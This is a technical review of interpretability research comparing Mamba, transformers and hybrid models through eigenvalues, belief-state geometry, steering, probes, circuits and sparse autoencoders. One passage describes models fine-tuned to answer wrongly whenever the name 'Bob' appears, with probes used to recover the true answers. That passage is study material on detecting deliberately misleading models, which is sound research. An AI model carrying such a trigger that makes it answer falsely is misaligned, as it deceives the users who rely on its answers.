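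### One eigenvalue measure for both

Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models*, nevertheless define an eigenvalue for attention that can differ from zero and one. They divide the infinite state by the softmax denominator at every token. With

η_t = sum over i ≤ t of exp(q_t · k_i)

the old state has to be rescaled whenever the denominator changes, so the transition matrix is

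A_t = (η_(t-1) / η_t) I

This is a single number for the whole state, and it can exceed one.

Suppose the query at token 10 has a score of 5 with one token and 0 with the other nine, so η = 157. If the query at token 11 scores 0 with all eleven tokens, then η = 11 and the eigenvalue is 14. If token 12 again matches one token with a score of 5, the eigenvalue drops to 0.07. In Mamba, a factor of 0.07 permanently erases most of the state, but in attention it means that the current query has a much better match than the previous query had, and the next token can still attend to everything. Rickenbach and colleagues recognise that values above one can undo values below one, which they call re-amplification.

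Across six architectures and five tasks, models that did well on tasks requiring long memory, such as classifying an image from its sequence of pixels, tended to have many eigenvalues near one. Eigenvalues near zero were common on tasks that required picking out specific items. In Olmo-3, a softmax transformer with about 7 billion parameters, nearly a quarter of the heads in the first layers showed the pattern called selective forgetting, and the share rose with depth. Adding a short convolution to softmax attention and Mamba-2 let both learn an associative recall task with one layer instead of two, and moved their eigenvalues toward zero.

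The most direct test greyed out pixels in 890 images that a model had classified correctly. Greying out pixels with eigenvalues near one caused about five times as many errors as greying out the same number with low eigenvalues. However, the model used "norm attention", in which a learned function of each token's own input sets η. This makes the eigenvalue an explicit gate, which it is not in softmax attention.

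The eigenvalues of softmax attention depend on an arbitrary choice of where to normalise. If the state stays unnormalised and the division happens at the readout, the layer gives the same outputs but every eigenvalue is one. With a normalised state, the product of the eigenvalues from token j to token t is η_j/η_t, but the actual weight of token j is exp(q_t · k_j)/η_t, because η_j cancels. If a text repeats one token, the eigenvalue at token t is (t − 1)/t for any weights. The spectra vary with the task, so they may still usefully summarise how sharply attention focuses, but unlike Mamba's eigenvalues, they do not measure how long a disturbance lasts. The method also excludes DeltaNet and its relatives, because it requires constant or diagonal transition matrices.

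### Belief states in transformers

Some prediction problems have a known recursive solution, which makes it possible to check whether a transformer uses it. In a hidden Markov process, a hidden state changes at random and produces a visible token at each step. An ideal predictor keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and updates it at every token:

new belief = b T^(x) / (sum of the entries of b T^(x))

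Here b is the old belief, written as a row of numbers, and the matrix T^(x) contains the probability of moving from each hidden state to each other state while producing token x. The update is Bayes' rule, and it has the form of a recurrent network.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. The beliefs that its texts produce form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map fitted to the 64-dimensional residual stream reproduced this fractal closely, as did a map fitted on 20 per cent of the data and tested on the rest. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the texts.

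They also trained a transformer on a process that repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ. In this process, several beliefs give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept information about tokens beyond the next one. This geometry appeared only when they combined the residual streams of all layers.

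### A parallel sum instead of a recursion

Transformers can represent these beliefs without carrying out the recursion. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. An attention head can add up contributions from earlier tokens, but each contribution reflects only the token it came from. The best the head can do is start from the average belief and add an independent correction for each token, which shrinks with the token's age.

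In one version of Mess3, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. Each state produces its own token with probability 0.6 and each of the others with 0.2. The influence of a token then shrinks by a factor of 0.55 per step. If the text repeats token A, the probability of A's hidden state is:

| Number of A's | Bayes' rule | Sum of corrections |
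|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| 5 | 0.815 | 0.896 |
| no limit | 0.818 | 0.926 |

Under Bayes' rule, another A adds less to the belief in A when that belief is already strong, but the sum omits this effect. If each state produced its own token with probability 0.8, the sum would approach 1.37, which is too large to be a probability.

The trained transformer's attention layer closely matched the sum. Its attention weights depended almost entirely on distance and fell by a factor of about 0.55 per token, and its value vectors pointed toward the corners of a triangle. After the attention layer, the residual stream contained a fractal close to the one the sum predicts, which differs from the fractal of correct beliefs. The feed-forward layer then transformed it into the correct geometry.

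When the hidden state changes often enough, the factor becomes negative and a token's influence alternates in sign with distance. A recurrent layer could represent this with one negative eigenvalue, but a single softmax head cannot because its attention weights are positive. The one-head transformer did learn an incomplete geometry. The two-head model solved the problem by using one head for even distances and the other for odd distances, with value vectors pointing in opposite directions.

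For Mess3, a layer can compute the sum with a simple recurrence, multiplying its old total by 0.55 and adding the new correction. A single Mamba-2 head could do this. The recurrence works because the attention weights don't depend on which tokens they connect. Piotrowski and colleagues caution that natural language is more complicated.

### The same geometry in recurrent networks

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and vanilla recurrent networks on the same three processes. One was Mess3. The other two have beliefs with only a few dimensions, although no finite set of hidden states can generate either process. All the architectures learned nearly identical geometries, which untrained networks lacked. In the transformers and LSTMs, the angles between represented beliefs matched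 the true angles with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) extends the comparison to Mamba, on a process with five hidden states. Mamba's predictions were off by 0.024 bits on average, compared with 0.049 for the transformer. Mamba's final layer had one cluster for each hidden state. LSTMs failed on this task, so their success in the other study may depend on the process. The paper suggests that this geometry is a "universal attractor", but it uses the term for where training leads, not how a state moves from token to token.

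Similar geometry appears in a large language model that was not trained on these processes. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that linear probes could read beliefs from the residual stream of Qwen3.5-9B while it processed sequences from hidden Markov models. Qwen3.5-9B combines recurrent layers with softmax attention, so a probe on its residual stream cannot separate the contributions of the two.

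If two networks both represent the correct belief after every text, the beliefs decoded from them follow the same path. Recording that path cannot reveal how either network computes it, but an intervention can. If an analyst shifts the represented belief in A by 0.01 after a long run of A's, a recurrent network that implements Bayes' rule retains about 0.0034 of the shift after one more A, because the update's derivative at its fixed point is 0.34. In the one-layer transformer, the correct belief appears only after the feed-forward layer, and later tokens attend to keys and values computed before that layer, so the shift changes one prediction but no later belief.

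In a deeper transformer, a shift in a middle layer can affect later tokens only through the layers above it, so it can pass from one token to another at most once per remaining layer. A recurrent network has no such limit. Two networks can therefore share a representation, including the angles between its points, without sharing the dynamics that fixed-point analysis describes.

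## Features and circuits compared between Mamba and transformers

Mamba and transformer language models learn from the same kinds of text, so researchers can compare a trained model of each kind. Such comparisons can support three separate claims: that interpretability tools developed for transformers work on Mamba, that the two models contain the same features, and that they compute those features by the same mechanism. The tools might work only because both models have a residual stream, and the models might share features because they predict the same text. An analysis of Mamba's dynamics would explain a transformer only if the mechanism were the same, and evidence for the first two claims does not establish that.

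### Steering, lenses and probes

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applied several interpretability tools developed for transformers to Mamba and RWKV. Its most closely matched comparison was between Mamba and the transformer BTLM, which each have about 3 billion parameters and were pretrained on the same dataset.

One tool was steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. The vector was the difference between two averages of the residual stream at the answer letter of multiple-choice questions: the average over answers that show a certain behaviour, such as accepting correction, minus the average over answers that do not. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and hardly affected sycophancy in either. These figures come from whichever layer gave the largest effect, so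 random differences between layers inflate them. At about 7 billion parameters, RWKV-5 responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours but more consistently across layers.

Paulo and colleagues also computed a steering vector from the recurrent states. Adding it to the state changed the models' behaviour, but combining it with the residual-stream vector helped only slightly more than using just one of them. They suggest this is because the residual-stream vector already changes the state. In the one-number network with a = 0.9, for example, adding 1 to the input at every token eventually shifts the state by 10.

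In another trial, a state vector for "Use French" was added only once, just before RWKV-5 began its answer, and the model wrote a story about dogs in French. After the first few French words, the text itself made more French likely, so the edit did not have to survive in the state for the whole story.

The tuned lens turns the residual stream at a middle layer into a next-token prediction. It uses a linear map plus a constant, trained separately for each layer so that the model's output step gives nearly the same prediction as it does after the last layer. In Mamba and RWKV-4, as in transformers, these predictions improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's earliest layers the lens mostly returned the input token, because Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens.

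Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer wrongly when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" did. They trained linear probes on easy Alice questions and tested whether the probes could recover the right answers to hard Bob questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe based on the difference between two averages scored 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM, a transformer. Another probe's overall scores are given as 0.76 in Mamba and 0.52 in BTLM, but BTLM's scores on the individual tasks average 0.71, so the gap may be much smaller. A detector for distinguishing the two kinds of prompt worked slightly better in BTLM.

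All of these tools except state steering work on the residual stream. Their success is useful to anyone who wants to monitor a Mamba model, but it reveals little about the recurrence.

### A partial circuit for identifying a name

A circuit is a set of components that together perform one task. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for one in a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. The task, which other researchers had studied in GPT-2, is to work out who receives a gift. In one prompt, three friends called Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and the text breaks off after "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The answer is Lucas, the only name that appears just once.

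Researchers ran the model on a second prompt with one name changed, copied activations from that run into the original run, and measured how far the answer moved toward the new one. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. In another test, they stopped every layer from passing prompt-specific information between tokens, then restored the most useful layers one at a time until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. Every resulting set included layers 15 and 39.

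In layer 39, the short convolution moves information about each name to the next token, where it enters the recurrent state. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the input to the state update for each name. When they subtracted one name's average and added another's, the model preferred the new name more than 95 per cent of the time. The averages for the first three names in a prompt were interchangeable across positions, but they worked poorly in place of those for the repeated names in the second sentence. An earlier layer must therefore mark names as repeated.

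How it does so is unknown, as is how later layers turn layer 39's output into an answer. The transformer tools located an important layer and made precise edits possible. But the study does not match Mamba's components with those of GPT-2's circuit, so it is evidence that the tools transfer and does not settle whether the two models share a mechanism.

### Blocking one token from reading another

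Attention knockout tests whether a prediction depends on a direct connection between two tokens. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2, Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 on 672 facts that all the models completed correctly. In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", "Beats Music" is the subject and the remaining words express the relation. In GPT-2, they zeroed the attention weight between the last token and an earlier one in nine consecutive layers. In Mamba, they did the same to the corresponding entries of the implicit attention matrix.

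| Last token blocked from reading | GPT-2 | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | large loss in later middle layers | the same | the same |
| Relation | large loss in early layers | effect only in late layers | effect only in late layers |
| First token of the text | large loss | little effect | little effect |
| Itself | little effect | large effect in late layers | little effect |

The dependence on the subject is the clearest common pattern, and Endy and colleagues also found it in Llama 3 and Mistral. The other rows are evidence against findings transferring generally between Mamba and transformers. In Mamba-1, blocking information flow from the last token to itself in the final nine layers even raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, regardless of its earlier value. Endy and colleagues have no explanation for this.

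Nguyen and colleagues had earlier found that in the last layers of Falcon-Mamba, the first token has a larger implicit attention weight than nearly all others, much like a transformer's attention sink. Endy and colleagues found that blocking the first token in the same model had no comparable effect on the answer. A large implicit attention weight therefore does not imply that the answer depends on that token.

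Endy and colleagues also sorted Mamba's channels by how quickly they decay. Blocking the subject in only the slowest third of channels did almost as much damage as blocking it in all of them, while blocking it in the fastest third had little effect. They sorted the channels using only the part of the decay fixed by training, ignoring the step size Δ, which varies from token to token. Still, the result agrees with the recall experiments of Airlangga and colleagues, in which early items depended on slow channels.

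The same intervention means something slightly different in each architecture. In Mamba, setting an implicit attention weight to zero changes the information that reaches the last token but leaves the recurrent state and the short convolution unchanged. If Mamba writes the subject's last word into the state one token late, as layer 39 did with names, some information about the subject enters at the first word of the relation. Blocking the relation would then remove that information too, which may account for part of the difference in the table.

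Sunku Mohan and colleagues report a sharper contrast in how the two architectures store facts. Ablating components linked to the step size in Mamba-130M raised its perplexity on all nine kinds of fact they tested, while a similar ablation in GPT-2 Small lowered perplexity on seven of the nine. They give Mamba's increase as 394.1 per cent, but that figure is for only one kind of fact (a programme's original network), and the others range from 46 to 475 per cent. The models were also not well matched. A transformer has no step size, so the ablated components do not correspond, and GPT-2 had been trained on a far smaller dataset.

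### Matching features by when they fire

Sparse autoencoders allow a more detailed comparison, because they split each model's residual stream into features that researchers can match one by one. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer that uses the same tokens and training data. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer of each model. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens.

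A correlation is hard to judge without a reference point, so they measured three:

| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second dictionary trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model trained from a different random seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average correlation between matched features by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. Individual neurons, also used as a baseline, showed almost no similarity between the models. The comparison slightly favours Mamba because its 24 layers offer twice as many candidate features as Pythia's 12, which makes close matches by chance more likely. Matched features also appeared at similar relative depths. Repeating the comparison with RWKV-4 gave slightly lower correlations.

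More than 30 per cent of the Pythia features had a match above 0.95. Wang and colleagues inspected matches close to 1 and found that most of these features fired on a single token, such as a punctuation mark or word ending. More abstract features mostly matched at 0.3 to 0.8, and features below about 0.2 rarely had a clear meaning. The closest matches are therefore the least informative about memory, because a feature for the current token needs no information from earlier text, and two models with the same tokens are almost certain to share it.

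### The claim of 99.98 per cent alignment

Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, reported that 99.98 per cent of Mamba-130M's features align with features of Pythia-70M. They recorded the tokens on which each feature was active, over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, and measured overlap by the Jaccard index:

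J = (tokens on which both features fire) / (tokens on which at least one fires)

Nagaraj and colleagues paired each Mamba feature with the Pythia feature that gave the highest J. The observed scores ran from 0.23 to 0.41. Even at 0.41, if both features fire equally often, each is silent on about 42 per cent of the tokens where the other fires. Yet they counted every pair above 0.35 as strongly aligned. They chose this cutoff from the observed scores and acknowledge that they had no baseline from random pairs.

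A baseline for chance overlap could change the conclusion. If two unrelated features each fire on half of all tokens, both fire on a quarter of tokens and at least one fires on three quarters, so J is 1/3 by chance. If each fires on 52 per cent of tokens, J is 0.35 by chance. The study counted any activation above zero as firing, which makes such high firing rates more likely.

The matching rule also let many Mamba features match the same Pythia feature. A Pythia feature that fired on every token would score 0.4 with any Mamba feature that fired on 40 per cent of tokens. This could explain why 12,285 of the 12,288 best scores fall between 0.35 and 0.41. Truly matched single-token features should score close to 1, and Wang and colleagues found many near-perfect matches for the same Mamba model.

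The study's design would limit its conclusion even if the scores were better. It compared only one layer of each model. Pythia-70M has about half as many parameters as Mamba-130M and six layers instead of 24, so the study cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of size. The Pythia dictionary had 32,768 features, compared with 12,288 for Mamba. Each Mamba feature was matched to one Pythia feature, which left at least 20,480 Pythia features without a match, so the study cannot show that Mamba represents what Pythia does.

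Researchers can avoid matching two dictionaries by training a single one, called a crosscoder, on both models at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applies this method to two kinds of transformer, and the crosscoder explains about 87 per cent of the variance in their activations. But the paper concludes that crosscoders still need considerable work before they capture the differences between structurally distinct models. Mamba differs from a transformer more than those two models differ from each other.

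### What matching features leave open

Wang and colleagues provide much stronger evidence than the later study, and their evidence supports the claim that small Mamba and Pythia models represent many of the same things. But both studies took their features from the residual stream, and neither compared Mamba's recurrent state with the transformer's key-value cache.

A Mamba feature and a transformer feature can be perfectly correlated even if the two models retain the underlying information differently. Suppose both models have a feature for "this text is a complaint" that fires on exactly the same tokens. Mamba may have kept the information in a state with a gate of 0.99 per token, in which case 13 per cent of the original write remains after 200 tokens. The transformer still has the original key and value in full, and whether it uses them depends on the current query.

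To separate them, a researcher could add the matched feature to both models at one token, keep the rest of the text fixed, and measure the effect on predictions 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens later. If the gates control Mamba's memory, the effect in Mamba should shrink at roughly the rate calculated from the gate values, unless other layers have copied the information. The transformer has no gate that would make the effect shrink in this way.

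### Induction in a transformer

Researchers have traced the mechanism most closely in associative recall, where a model has to find a pair it saw earlier. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, give the example

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → 3

The letters are keys and the numbers are values. The final C is the query, and the answer is the number that followed the earlier C. In ordinary text, the same ability lets a model complete a surname after seeing the full name once.

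A transformer usually solves this by induction, which takes two attention layers:

1. At the token 3, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and copies C into the residual stream. The vector at that position now represents "3, preceded by C".
2. At the final C, a head in the second layer looks for a position preceded by C. It finds the token 3 and copies the value 3 to the output.

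The model has thus stored the association at the value token before the question arrives. A single attention layer cannot do this, because when it computes the key for token 3, that token's vector does not yet contain C.

### Where small models store the association

Arora and colleagues trained small two-layer models on lists of 32 key-value pairs and tested where each model associates a key with its value. They replaced the relevant key with another symbol, removing the information needed for the answer, and then restored the original vector at one position in the second layer's input. If restoring the value token's vector recovers the correct answer, the first layer has already moved the key to that position, as induction requires. If restoring the query's vector recovers it, the first layer alone has already retrieved the answer.

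The table shows the probability of the correct answer, as a percentage, for the largest models. The Based model alternates short convolutions with linear attention.

| Model | Original | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
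| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Softmax attention and Based use induction across two layers, whereas Mamba and DeltaNet solve the task in the first layer. Accuracy scores alone would not have revealed this, since they show only a difference of about nine points between softmax attention and Mamba. A separate experiment confirmed that Mamba can solve the task with only one layer. It reached 96 per cent accuracy, whereas one-layer attention failed.

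### The short convolution makes the association

Mamba's first layer needs the short convolution to associate C with the 3 that follows it. The layer computes the key and value of each write from the same token's vector. At the token 3, that vector initially contains only 3, so the state update alone could store 3 under the key 3 but not under the key C. The convolution mixes neighbouring tokens before the write, so the layer can compute the key from C and the value from 3. At the final C, the layer retrieves the stored value from the state.

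Arora and colleagues checked this by restoring the original vector at the convolution's output. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the first layer's convolution carried information about the key to the *next key* (F in the example), one token after the value. In the tenth, the second layer's convolution carried it to the value. Mamba therefore associates keys with values through its convolution and uses its recurrent state to hold and retrieve the result. Mamba failed to learn the task when they removed the convolution or reduced its window to one token, but a window of two tokens was enough.

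Pretrained models show the same one-token delay. Wang and colleagues gave Mamba-130M random sequences of the form A B … A, where the correct continuation is B. They replaced the recurrent state just before the second A with one from a sequence that had a different token in place of B. This lowered the logit of B by 8 to 10 when done in layer 17, and by at most about 2 in layer 20, the next most important layer. The information had entered layer 17's state one token after B, and the convolution had gathered it from both A and B. The larger model shows the same delay for names in layer 39, so the delay is a fairly consistent property of Mamba. None of these researchers can explain the delay, since the convolution could combine A and B at B itself.

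Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. This is true at a general level, because both first associate neighbouring tokens and later retrieve the association. Arora and colleagues initially contrasted Mamba's direct retrieval with induction, but later decided that direct retrieval also counts as induction in this broad sense. However, the two architectures use different components and different numbers of layers, and they store the result at different tokens.

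Mamba's convolution adds only zero eigenvalues to the Jacobian, so fixed-point analysis can use the network's eigenvalues to measure how long an association lasts, but not to explain how Mamba formed it. In the transformer, the eigenvalues don't measure how long the association lasts either, because it is stored in a cache that does not decay.

### When the convolution is not available

A convolution can easily handle neighbouring pairs. To make the distance vary, Arora and colleagues built a second task from an artificial grammar that generates tree-shaped structures. Each query asks for the parent of a symbol, which may be several tokens away. Related words can also be separated in natural language, as in "John had some chicken", where "had some" comes between the person and the food.

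Mamba performed best, and most architectures kept the mechanism they had used before. Mamba without its convolution, however, changed its mechanism and now learned the task, and its largest model scored 93.4 per cent. Restoring the value token repaired most of its answers, so it had switched to induction across two layers. Its first layer evidently used the recurrent state to bring the two symbols together, as an attention head does in a transformer.

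The architecture therefore does not determine which mechanism the model learns. Mamba can learn something closer to a transformer's solution when the task requires it and the convolution offers no shortcut. But released Mamba models do have convolutions, and these experiments used small models trained on artificial data. Researchers would have to test a large model directly to learn which mechanism it uses for a given task.

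### Gates that respond too late

One retrieval failure in larger models comes directly from having to decide what to keep while reading. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, studied two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt named a person and then listed a phone book, and the model had to return that person's number. Because the question came first, the model needed to keep only one entry, so state size should not have been the limit, but accuracy still fell as the phone book grew.

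The models did much better when the word "target" stood directly before the right entry. This marker more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books. Yarden and colleagues traced the improvement to the step size Δ, which serves as Mamba's gate. They copied the values of Δ at the number's ten digits from a run with the marker into a run without it. This alone raised accuracy almost to the level with the marker, and copying in the other direction removed the benefit. Multiplying Δ at those digits by a well-chosen constant made retrieval nearly perfect.

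The state update can therefore do the task if its gates have the right values, but the gates receive the information too late. With the marker, a linear probe could tell the target entry from the others after one or two layers, whereas without it the probe needed nearly ten layers to reach its best accuracy. The gates lagged several layers behind the probe, although the state updates that mattered most for retrieval were in the early and middle layers.

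A transformer doesn't have this deadline because it keeps the keys and values of every entry, so its last token can still retrieve the name after the model has processed the whole phone book. Mamba has to identify the entry in time to write it strongly to its state, and then retain it through later writes. Comparing residual streams could reveal a feature for "this is the requested entry" in both models without revealing the failure, because in Mamba the feature appears after the layers that needed it.

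## Models that combine recurrent and softmax layers

A model can keep recurrent layers and still look up exact details if some of its other layers use softmax attention. By late 2026, several major developers had released such hybrids:

| Model family | Recurrent layer | Recurrent to softmax layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet | 3 to 1 |
| Olmo Hybrid | Gated DeltaNet | 3 to 1 |
| Kimi Linear | Kimi Delta Attention | about 3 to 1 |
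| Olmicro | Gated DeltaNet | 4 to 1 |
| Granite 4.0-H | Mamba-2 | 9 to 1 |

Falcon-H1 runs softmax attention and Mamba side by side in each layer. The largest Zamba2 model has 81 layer positions, 13 of which include softmax attention with shared weights, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). NVIDIA's Nemotron models also combine Mamba layers with softmax attention. Olmo Hybrid, released by the research institute Ai2, lets its transition matrices have negative eigenvalues, according to *OLMo Hybrid 7B*. Small models needed this wider range of eigenvalues to compute parity.

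The evidence on quality mostly favours hybrids. Zhang and colleagues trained Kimi Linear, a hybrid with 48 billion parameters, and a softmax-only model with the same recipe. The hybrid scored higher on every task they evaluated and needed up to 75 per cent less cache, as expected if only a quarter of the layers keep a cache. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports that hybrids often match or outperform models that use only attention. But when Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid in March 2026, it wrote in *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* that researchers had not agreed on whether the benefits justified the cost of scaling hybrids.

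### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese developer MiniMax built large hybrids and then abandoned the design. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a 456-billion-parameter model that combines softmax attention with lightning attention, a form of linear attention. The model used a quarter of the computation DeepSeek R1 did to generate 100,000 tokens. Its successor, M2, uses softmax attention in every layer.

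In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, explains why MiniMax chose full attention for the model. MiniMax's earlier hybrids had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at larger scale they were clearly worse at reasoning that connects several facts. The team found proxy tests that revealed this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. However, they could not tell whether those tests would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses.

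Small experiments suggest why ordinary tests can miss such a weakness. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), the best 340-million-parameter versions of six recurrent designs averaged between 43.6 and 45.6 per cent across six short tests. The best Gated DeltaNet version had no softmax layers.

Software was another obstacle. Sun lists sensitivity to low numerical precision and the difficulty of reusing work between requests that begin with the same text. A program can reuse a key-value cache up to any token, but a recurrent layer updates its state in place, as *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) points out, so the program has to save a copy of the state at every point it may need to return to.

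*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) repeats this account, but its published comparisons are between full attention and sliding-window attention, which reads only recent tokens. They do not measure how much accuracy a model loses by using recurrent layers. MiniMax chose sparse attention for its next model, M3, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. Sparse attention applies softmax to selected tokens instead of using a recurrent layer with a fixed-size state.

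### Analysing recurrent layers inside a hybrid

Like Kimi K3, any hybrid with a growing key-value cache has no fixed-size state as a whole, and therefore no fixed points. In Qwen3.5, the first three layers are recurrent and receive nothing from a cache, so they form a fixed-size recurrent network of their own. Every later recurrent layer has an update of the form

S_t = A(u_t) S_(t-1) + W(u_t)

where the input u_t depends on the current token, the recurrent states below and the caches below. If an analyst records u_t at every token of a text, the exact formulas for edits and decay still apply to that layer for those inputs.

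A cache can also preserve a disturbance that has decayed in the recurrent layers. Suppose a scalar recurrent state has a gate of 0.9, and an edit raises the state by 1. After 100 tokens, less than 0.00003 of the edit remains in the state. But if the softmax layer above copies the state into its value vectors, the value it stored one token after the edit is still too high by 0.9. A head that attends to that token passes the full error upward. So the hybrid can still depend on its starting state even if every recurrent layer contracts.

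Under constant input, the recurrent states can still settle even though the softmax layers' caches keep growing. Olmicro is a simple example because it has no position encodings. When a text repeats one token, Olmicro's lowest recurrent layers converge if they contract. The output of the first softmax layer then approaches a limit, though only at a rate of 1/t, and the recurrent layers above it follow. An analyst can therefore look for fixed points of the recurrent states, even though the growing caches prevent the model as a whole from having one.

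### Gather-and-Aggregate heads

Analysts also need to know what each kind of layer contributes. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) found that a few heads retrieve facts from a prompt. They first studied MMLU, a multiple-choice test in which a model must connect the right answer to its letter. They cut the transformer Llama-3.1-8B down to its first 18 layers and kept only one head in each of the last two of those. This model still scored 66 per cent, but removing either head lowered its score to about 25 per cent, the same as guessing.

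The heads work in two stages:

1. A Gather head collects the content of each answer option at the line break that ends it.
2. An Aggregate head at the end of the prompt attends to those line breaks and copies information from the one that matches.

Bick and colleagues found the same two stages in Falcon-Mamba-7B and in Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama. The Mamba models' implicit attention was less sharply focused, so they needed more heads. The shortened Llama kept 98 per cent of its MMLU score with one Aggregate head, while the shortened Falcon-Mamba needed four Mamba channels to keep 86 per cent.

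Replacing a single layer of a Llamba model with Llama's version usually helped little or lowered the score, but replacing layer 17, which contains strong Aggregate heads, raised it from 33 to 50 per cent. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) builds on this result by disabling heads one at a time to find which attention heads a hybrid should keep.

Researchers stopped nine softmax heads in the hybrid Zamba2-7B from reading anything at the last token. The MMLU score fell from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent, while scores on tests of general knowledge stayed at about 70. The lookup needed for MMLU clearly depends on softmax attention. But the researchers left all the recurrent layers unchanged, so the experiment could not show whether those layers affect what the softmax heads look up.

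### The Encode and Address blocks

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, tested that possibility directly. Each prompt contains a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood", and a question about one key. They begin the model's answer with "The value of mango is", so the next word should be "wood". They used 100 prompts in each of three formats, one of which puts the value before the key.

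Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, numbered from 0, with a softmax layer after every three recurrent ones. When the researchers cut the model off at successively later layers, its accuracy stayed at chance until they included softmax layer 19, which they call the reader. They then intervened on each block of three recurrent layers, either by removal, which sets the block's recurrent output to zero at every token, or by transplantation, which takes the output at the last token of a prompt with the same dictionary but a different question and inserts it at the last token of the original prompt.

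| Block | Accuracy after removal | Reader's attention to the right entry after removal | Transplant changes the answer to the other prompt's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | 1.00 | 0.83 | – |
| Encode (layers 0–2) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Address (layers 16–18) | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

In the other two formats, transplanting the Address block's output changed the answer in 97% and 98% of cases, while transplanting any other block's output had no effect. Removing blocks alone would have identified the wrong block, because the model still answers correctly without the Address block. Later softmax layers recover the answer, although the model's preference for it is only half as strong.

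The Encode block seems to need no memory for this task. When Zeng and colleagues replaced it with a fixed linear map that treats each token separately, accuracy stayed at 1.00. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.6 to 44.7, so the block does more than the map on such text. The large drop after removing the block shows that later layers depend on its output, but not that they depend on anything in its recurrent state.

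The Address block mainly determines the reader's query. When the researchers computed the query without this block but kept the original keys, the reader selected the right entry in about half of the prompts. When they kept the original query but computed the keys without the block, it selected the right entry in every prompt.

### Copying the recurrent state

Next, Zeng and colleagues copied the recurrent state instead of the last token's output. They ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the states of the three Address layers from one run to the other, and let the receiving run process its own last token. The answer changed to the other prompt's in 99% of cases. Copying the states of the Encode block, or of the block just before the Address block, had no effect. Giving the Address block the other prompt's input at the last token while keeping its own state also had no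 effect. The state of the Address block therefore contains the identity of the requested key.

This is strong evidence that a trained hybrid uses part of its recurrent state, but only over a short distance. The two prompts, and therefore their states, are identical up to the key in the question. The copy therefore changes only what the state carries from the question and the start of the answer, which repeats the key just before the state is copied. If the copied states include the stored inputs of the short convolution, which usually cover the previous three tokens, some of the effect could come from those inputs. Researchers could put more text between the question and the answer, without repeating the key, and check whether the effect fades at the rate predicted from the gates.

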